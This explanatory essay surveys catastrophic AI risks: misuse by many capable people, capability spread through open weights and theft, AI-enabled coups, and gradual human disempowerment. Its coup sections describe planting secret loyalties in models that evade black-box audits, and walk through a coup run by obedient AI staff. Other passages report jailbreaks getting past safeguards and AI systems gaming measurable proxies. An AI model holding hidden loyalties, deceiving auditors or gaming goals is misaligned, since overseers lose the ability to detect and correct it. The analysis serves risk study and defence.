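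Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### How the risk grows with the number of capable people

A simple formula shows why the number of capable people matters so much:

expected catastrophes a year = capable people × share who want to cause one × chance that such a person succeeds in a given year

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose the share is exactly one in a million, the yearly chance of success is 2 percent, and both stay fixed as the number of capable people rises.

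| Capable people | Capable and willing | Catastrophes a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 5 million | 5 | 0.1 | 10 years |

With 5 million capable people, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 63 percent. To bring the risk back to what it was with 500 people, defenders would have to cut an attacker's yearly chance of success from 2 percent to 0.0002 percent.

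The share of people who would like to do harm may not stay fixed as more people gain these skills. Long scientific training probably screens out some of them, in which case they would make up a larger share of the newly capable than of the experts. On the other hand, many violent people are impulsive and might not finish even a fairly easy project. Bostrom also expects imitators after a first attack, so the attempts would not be independent.

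Halving the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe would halve the figures in the table, but Bostrom guesses that it would reduce the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attacks devastation would take. Suppose the number of attackers needed lies between 1 and 10,000, with each of the four tenfold ranges equally likely. Halving the attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about 30 percent of a tenfold range, and each range has a 25 percent chance of containing the number needed, so the probability is about 7.5 percent.

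### Surveillance as a remedy

Bostrom doubts that technological development can be stopped altogether, and he thinks stopping it would itself be a catastrophe. He concludes that to protect the world against Type 1 vulnerabilities in general, states would need to be able to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction.

He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. He estimates this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Every country would have to take part, since a single state that refused could shelter an attacker who kills billions. A vulnerability might appear with only hours or days of warning, so states would have to build the system beforehand, though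 they could leave it mostly switched off.

Bostrom does not claim that, on balance, anyone should build this system, and he lists many of the dangers himself. It could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and people who knew that everything they did was recorded might stop expressing unpopular opinions. If a world government enforced the system and fell into the wrong hands, no other country would be left to show that things could be done better.

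Errors would be a serious problem even under a decent government. If the software watched the 5 million capable people in the example and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 5,000 innocent people along with five plotters, or about a thousand for each plotter. That is ten times the ratio Bostrom imagines the public accepting for imprisonment, and he imagines them accepting it only after a few great cities have been ruined.

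It is also doubtful that restrictions of this kind would work for AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. States could partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. A trained AI model has no such bottleneck, since anyone who has the file can copy it. Bostrom notes that even though states spent the Cold War in fear of nuclear annihilation, they did not get rid of most of the weapons.

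Narrower controls avoid many of these objections. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling synthesis machines to everyone. He thinks such measures would protect against only some black balls. But pathogens are the most discussed Type 1 threat, and making a pathogen still takes physical materials, so partial protection could help a lot.

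### How dangerous abilities spread

Dangerous skills spread most directly when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview shows how little time a developer gains by withholding a model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the paper reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's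 safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also studied GLM-5.3 and found it highly capable.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same freedom. Running a stolen copy costs far less than training a leading model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, put the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. It also reported that a leading model had already leaked at least once, and perhaps twice.

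A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by a method called distillation. The competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires only the access that a customer has. Limits on the number of questions per account slow this down, but a determined copier can open many accounts. The security experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of such attacks was very uncertain.

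Know-how can leak too. A better training method may let a rival build a similar model with less computing power. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an outsider can learn some of these methods from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so guarding a single file does not protect them.

Finally, falling costs spread abilities even if nobody publishes, steals or copies anything. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of using different models for hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents, counting only tasks that both models always solved.

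### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are now about three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

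Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind closed models in hacking. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found little change in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held by December, but that open-weight models had become more capable, with one matching a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

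The real lag may be longer than these figures. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers may also reach a given score in private well before they release a model. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

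### Protecting the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
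| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers and off individual laptops, but has no defence against insiders. SL3 adds protection against insiders by giving fewer people access and making them use software that hinders copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building, which works because leading models are so large. If the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy them, even using the whole connection.

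Outsiders have trouble finding out which security level a developer meets. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said this was "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered a personal estimate instead. In 2024 RAND thought that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require much more investment than companies were on course to make. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for the top level, appeared only in 2026.

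Better security prevents theft, which is only one of the ways dangerous skills spread. If open-weight models reach the same ability within half a year, preventing a theft delays that spread by half a year at most. The delay is still valuable, because defenders have no time to prepare if someone steals the newest model.

### Restricting access or preparing for its loss

Advocates of strict nonproliferation want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts their account of the danger but argues that they confuse controlling frontier models with restricting a fixed ability. The best models at any given time always need enormous computing clusters, which governments can find. But preventing misuse means restricting a fixed ability,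 such as helping a novice make smallpox, and the cost of achieving any fixed ability keeps falling.

She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues add that restriction gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks good uses.

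Toner's alternative is to treat the time between when an ability first appears and when it spreads widely as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power grid and water system operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Toner does support limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the release of open weights. Better forecasts also give people more time to prepare, because they can start before the ability exists.

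The Mythos case is a fair test of the idea. Anthropic gave the model first to selected defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model arrived. But somebody still has to write a fix for each flaw, and users have to install it. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. After a rush of critical vulnerabilities, Lambert reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (October 2026), though he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

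For now, the US government places few restrictions on open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly cover only closed models. So in practice, adaptation is the main defence once a capable model is public.

Whether adaptation is enough depends on how long the preparations take. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks, so a buffer of four to seven months is useful against hacking, but vaccine factories and new equipment for power stations take years. Cyberattacks also tend to vary in size, and defenders can learn from the smaller ones, while a pathogen of the kind Bostrom describes might give them no second chance. The case for restriction is therefore strongest in biology, where even a short delay matters and governments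 can control materials as well as models. Toner does not promise that her approach will work, and writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

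## The view that a small group could seize power with obedient AI workers

Even if dangerous skills never spread, and AI systems did exactly what their users wanted, the few people who control those systems could endanger everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers into the parliament building. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out. They did not, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

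In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, so a leader would no longer need the consent of thousands of people. A handful of people, or just one, could then seize power, even in an established democracy.

A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be exposed. As a rough illustration, suppose each person involved has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If it needs five, the chance is about 77 percent. Real people do not decide independently, since soldiers often side with whoever they expect to win, but a plotter still has to worry about what they will do.

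Copies of one AI model are a much weaker check on a plot than the same number of people, because a thousand copies given the same order will mostly respond in the same way. Whether the plot fails everywhere or meets no resistance depends on whether their training makes them refuse.

Better alignment does not solve this problem, because a model perfectly aligned with a would-be dictator would never leak the plan, take a bribe or back out. This kind of takeover only requires the AIs to obey, unlike Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AI copies have to conspire against their owners.

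### Loyal staff, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. In the most overt, a head of government or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The systems would have to do those jobs about as well as people do, which requires only human-level AI. They could even be somewhat worse, since a ruler may prefer a mediocre officer who always obeys to an excellent one who might not. Replacing an army would also take drones and robots, because soldiers do physical work.

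Someone with no authority over the army could instead hide a loyalty in a model that the army buys. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without its users or auditors knowing. That actor might be a foreign state or the head of an AI company. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts this with an open loyalty, such as a published instruction to favour the developer, which customers and the press can at least object to.

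Something similar has already happened with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, people found that it was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to the research agenda, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended and arose from information the model had about its own origins. Even if so, the model was in public use before anyone outside the company noticed the behaviour.

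Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a deliberately planted loyalty. They trained small open-weight models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only converse with the models, and did not know which politician to ask about, found nothing. Even when they knew, the best technique exposed the loyalty in at most 17 percent of attempts. Checking the training data worked much better, though it became less precise when harmless data heavily outnumbered the data used to plant the loyalty.

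According to *Secretly loyal AIs*, an AI system could plant such a loyalty with only junior-level ability in software engineering, security and machine-learning research, if it could also carry a project through and get past oversight. But a coup would probably need a model that recognises opportunities by itself and chooses when to act. That takes something like the judgement of a capable human conspirator, and the research agenda leaves open whether current methods could produce such a model.

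A small group could also keep the strongest systems for itself and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons development while everyone else has only weaker ones. Davidson and colleagues have superhuman abilities in mind here, so this mechanism comes closest to needing superintelligence. But a system can surpass people at hacking without surpassing them in nearly every field, and a large number of competent systems might be enough. By the estimates given earlier, the leading companies could run millions of agents. An executive who secretly controlled one million agents with professional skills would have more hackers and analysts than any intelligence agency.

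That advantage might not last long. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the group would have to turn its lead into lasting power within that time, unless its private models were much further ahead than the public ones. Thieves who copied a leading model's weights would have the same limited time.

### A coup from start to finish

Suppose a head of government expects to lose the next election, and the country's ministries already rely heavily on AI systems. None of these systems is better at its job than a capable professional.

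1. The leader's office orders AI staff for every ministry and has them take instructions only from the leader. A government lawyer might once have refused to approve the contract. Now an AI system reviews contracts, and it also works for the leader.
2. The leader asks for files on judges, journalists and opposition politicians. Hundreds of officers would once have had to read the intercepted messages, and any of them could have gone to a newspaper. Software reads everything and tells nobody else.
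3. The leader wants an emergency decree that postpones the election. Lawyers could once have resigned in protest, which would have warned the public. An AI system drafts the decree overnight.
4. The police and prosecutors receive orders to charge the opposition's leaders. A whole office could once have refused. With AI preparing the cases, the leader needs only a few willing officials to sign them.
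5. Parliament tries to meet and cancel the decree. In Seoul, soldiers held back at this point. Here, armed drones and robots surround the building, because their software accepts any order that is formally valid.
6. The public goes on strike. In March 1920, the leaders of the Kapp Putsch occupied Berlin's government quarter, but officials would not work for them, a general strike stopped the country, and the coup collapsed within five days. In this country, AI keeps the tax offices, banks and power grid running until the strikers run out of money.

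The fifth step is the hardest. If the army still consisted mostly of people, the coup could fail outside parliament even if the earlier steps had gone smoothly. The first four steps need only office software, so they could become possible much sooner. They might also be enough for an elected leader willing to weaken the courts and the press over several years without sending in troops. Unlike in gradual disempowerment, someone would still be seizing power.

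The plan is also dangerous for the leader. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI systems and can't easily use people to control them. If the systems are misaligned, they could take power for themselves.

### Who may limit a model's use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer that foresees such uses could refuse to allow them. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, shows what can happen when a developer refuses. The dispute was about who decides what a military AI may do, though it did not involve a coup.

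The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but sought to keep those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

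On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department applied the label.

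Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. On August 27, the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had no reasonable basis for the designation. The court also said the department was free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

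On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. The majority also considered it the Secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

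On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in late November. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

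Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports the government with the serious objection that a military cannot plan around a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. A company with a veto over military operations would itself be a small group with a great deal of power, which is part of what Davidson and colleagues fear. But Amodei's point about surveillance is also strong. Some limits on the state were never written into law because the work took too many people, and a promise to act lawfully does not restore those limits once AI can do the work.

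Anthropic's refusal would have been a weak safeguard against a coup however the courts ruled. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use. The department could also turn to competitors. To stop an order given during a coup, the model itself would have to refuse it.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to make and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, including rules that bind their own executives. One such rule would require models to put the law above the person giving them orders, much as American soldiers swear to defend the Constitution rather than the president.

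This is hard because people disagree in a crisis about what the law requires. Two courts reached opposite results within a month on much the same conduct by the Department of War, though under different statutes. A model deployed outside a parliament would have only seconds to decide what the law requires. Narrow rules, such as never using force against a legislature or a court, would be easier to follow than a general duty to interpret the constitution.

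A model that can refuse its commander is also harder to control, and it may refuse a legitimate order by mistake. Declining and doing nothing else would be safer than acting against the person it suspects. Refusal alone would have been enough to stop the imagined coup at any step.

Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that auditors looking for hidden loyalties should inspect the training data as well as question the finished model. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) thinks defenders have structural advantages against this threat, though they still have work to do. These advantages shrink when the culprit runs the company and can choose the auditors or withhold the data. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates insiders' technical ability as high because they already have legitimate access to the training systems. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore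 recommends that developers limit and check everyone's access to those systems, including executives'.

Governments could set rules for their own use of AI, especially in the military. A legislature could require several officials to approve any domestic use of armed AI systems, and require the systems to keep records that legislators can inspect. Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If no single model runs more than a third of a country's drones, for example, a hidden loyalty in one model is less likely to decide whether an attempt to seize power succeeds. Using several providers helps much less if they all train on similar data or have all agreed to obey the same person.

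### Would rivals or the need for force prevent a coup?

Competition is an obstacle to a company that wants to seize power, because rival companies have models nearly as good and could help the government defend itself. But competition also weakens a company that tries to restrain the government, as Hegseth's remark about other vendors showed. Competition would largely disappear as a check if a government merged its country's leading developers into one project.

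Rival states are a weaker check on a domestic coup. They could expose a plot or impose sanctions, but they rarely invade to restore another country's constitution, especially if that country has nuclear weapons. They might even help the plotters more than they hinder them, because the plotters could cite foreign competition as a reason for secrecy and emergency powers.

The need for physical force is a stronger objection. Software cannot arrest anyone, and armies still consist mostly of people, who can put down their weapons or turn off the machines. For now this probably rules out the extreme case, in which one person rules without any human supporters. But if AI does the planning, surveillance and administration, a coup that once needed much of the army may need only a few loyal units. The risk would therefore grow as AI takes over more jobs, and new orders for autonomous weapons would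 matter more than a new model's test scores.

### Spreading power without spreading dangerous skills

Giving more people access to the strongest AI is an obvious way to keep a few people from controlling it, but it also makes misuse more likely. A model that helps an opposition party investigate the government might also help a terrorist make a pathogen. Publishing the model's weights would do the most to break a monopoly but would also give up the most control over misuse.

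The conflict is less severe if access goes to institutions instead of everyone. Suppose 10,000 people working for parliaments, courts, auditors and opposition parties gain access to a model with dangerous abilities. Under the earlier illustrative figures for misuse, they would add one catastrophe every 5,000 years on average, compared with one every ten years if 5 million people had access.

Institutions also don't need models with every ability. A court that checks whether the government is spying on its opponents needs a model that reads documents well, but not one that can design viruses. Developers could share general skills widely, give hacking skills to vetted defenders, and withhold the most dangerous biological skills from nearly everyone.

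Someone still has to decide which institutions are legitimate, and a leader planning a coup would want to make that decision. Monitoring for misuse raises the same problem, because such a leader could use a system like Bostrom's panopticon to find people planning a protest.

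## The view that people could lose influence gradually, without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no human or machine tries to seize it. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over one job after another because AI did it better or for less money. Eventually the economy, the state and culture would no longer depend on people, and the incentives to serve them would weaken. In the worst case, people would be unable to secure even food and shelter.

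This argument requires AI that does most jobs well and cheaply enough that organisations which keep relying on people lose out to those that don't. It does not require superintelligence or a sudden jump in ability.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions cannot run without them. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them do because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

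States also need people. They rely largely on taxes from citizens' work, and even a dictator needs guards. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states built schools and widened political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. If AI replaced those workers, soldiers and guards, states would have less reason to provide schooling or political rights.

Culture depends on people because ideas and customs have to spread from one person to another. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such an ideology going without many human followers. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of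 prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. But people did the posting, because they found Sydney entertaining, so the example is weak evidence that a culture could survive without people.

### How a loss in one system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on a healthy state to correct a bad economy, because institutions can also influence each other for the worse. Tobacco companies, for example, spent their profits on lobbying and advertising for decades. Even a successful correction may move the problem elsewhere.

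Suppose AI replaces most office workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government no longer depends on taxes from its citizens, who now depend on its payments. It loses little revenue if they are unhappy, and it can threaten to stop paying them. People have lost their bargaining power as workers and rely entirely on their power as voters, which the same technology may be weakening.

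Competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back from automating. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and a country that limits automation may end up with a weaker economy and army. Expectations also speed up automation. If students think AI will soon do accounting, fewer of them study it, and employers then have to rely on AI sooner.

A gradual loss of influence may at first look like ordinary teamwork. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first compete in teams that include AI assistants. If they let the assistant's values replace their own and their teams still win, important work could drift from what people want even while people are nominally doing it (*Who's in Charge?* (2026)).

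### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy to countries whose governments depend on revenue from oil or minerals rather than on their citizens' work. Such countries often neglect schools and public services, because that revenue comes in whether or not the population is educated. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason.

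Oil does not always have this effect. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Each country had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person and kept the same ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think credible threats of revolt push rulers to share the money. Drago and Laine doubt this would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

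Norway is a more hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not, which is encouraging for rich democracies. However, oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norwegians still do nearly all the country's work. Neither Norway nor any other democracy has yet shown that it can survive when its citizens' work is worth almost nothing.

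Changes in the sources of government revenue would give some warning. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when governments' accounts start to resemble those of oil states.

### When measurable goals replace real ones

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes another way people could lose control of institutions that still appear to work for them. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, but trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure than for goals that are hard to measure. Institutions therefore increasingly pursue measurable substitutes for the hard-to-measure goals.

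For example, suppose a city tells its police to reduce reported crime. They can prevent crimes or discourage people from reporting them. An AI system that tries thousands of strategies will find many that discourage reporting, including some that no official would recognise as cheating. The city notices the problem and adds a survey of how safe residents feel. The system then finds ways to make residents feel safe, such as hiding police failures from them.

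At first people can keep correcting the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them, and they delegate the correcting to AI that also works towards something measurable. People may be getting richer throughout, so there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a late change of mind would fail, because once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone who does anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want to go back.

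Christiano describes how people could gradually lose influence if researchers fail at alignment. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that this could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked, because competition would still push users to ask for the wrong things. Success in alignment research would therefore remove much of Christiano's worry but only part of theirs.

### What limits a wage when AI can do the job

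If AI can do a whole job, an employer has no reason to pay a person much more than the AI would cost. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds an economic model in which computing can eventually do all valuable work, including physical work through machines. In the long run, wages cannot exceed this limit:

highest wage = computing needed to do the worker's job × price of that computing

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year, and an AI system that does the entire job initially costs $240,000 a year in computing. The table shows the most the bookkeeper could be paid if demand for the work stays the same.

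| Year | Computing cost, halving yearly | Highest pay | Computing cost, falling fivefold yearly | Highest pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $240,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $1,920 | $1,920 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $384 | $384 |

With the slower fall, the bookkeeper notices nothing for two years, and then their pay halves every year. The faster fall matches the low end of the earlier estimates for the price of a fixed level of performance.

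The price of work need not fall forever, because computing has other uses. A person who keeps the books frees computing for another job, so their work still has value. Restrepo concludes that wages settle at a positive level while the economy keeps growing with the supply of computing. Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. For instance, if total wages stayed constant and output grew by 18 percent a year, a labour share of 60 percent would fall to about 11 percent in ten years and 2 percent in twenty.

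Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI, which in his comparison means an economy where people do all the work and have no computing. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and earn what they did in that economy, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. But today's wages are already higher than that, partly because machines do so much of the work, so they could fall a long way without contradicting his result. The argument also weakens if people in the zone have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo replies that people own the land too, but that does little to help those who rent.

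### What could keep wages up

Wages hold up when some necessary tasks still require people and not too many workers compete to do them. Suppose making a product takes ten steps and machines take over nine. The people who do the tenth step limit how much the factory can produce, so their work becomes more valuable. But if everyone who lost a job in the other nine steps applies for the tenth, pay falls.

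Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this as a race. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, while investment in machines raises the value of the tasks left to them. They simulated four cases:

| Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise along with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
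| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about three years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

Korinek and Suh chose the speeds, so these results are illustrations of the model, not forecasts. They also depend on having enough raw materials. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peaked after about ten years even in the slowest case.

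The fourth case may fit uneven, human-level AI best. If systems stay poor at some necessary tasks, people keep their bargaining power in those tasks. But wages in this case take nine years to recover, and governments could change a great deal in that time.

Society can also reserve some jobs for people after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. A customer's preference for people offers less protection than a legal rule. Restrepo expects people to keep working in hospitality and live performance, but he thinks their pay would remain below the cost of an AI substitute, because otherwise employers would switch. Drago and Laine add that somebody has to be able to pay for human work. Parents may want a human teacher, but a government that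 no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund the school.

### The labour market in late 2026

US employment figures do not yet show a collapse. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Hourly wages had risen 3 percent over a year and prices 3.7 percent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than it had a year earlier. AI is not the only possible cause. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to interest rates and inflation.

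The bank Goldman Sachs tried to isolate the effect of AI by counting layoffs that companies attributed to it, and found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with some 135 million full-time workers. The count leaves out companies that stopped hiring or let teams shrink as people left. But a company may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut staff to pay for AI that does not do their work. The monthly numbers also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 such cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

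Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. The difference between this and the layoff figure, 111,000, doesn't measure how many jobs AI has created, because the layoff figure counts announcements while the construction figure estimates employment above a trend. Much of the construction work also ends when the buildings are finished. The construction estimate shows the race in Korinek and Suh's model, as investment in machines has raised demand for physical work that machines can't yet do.

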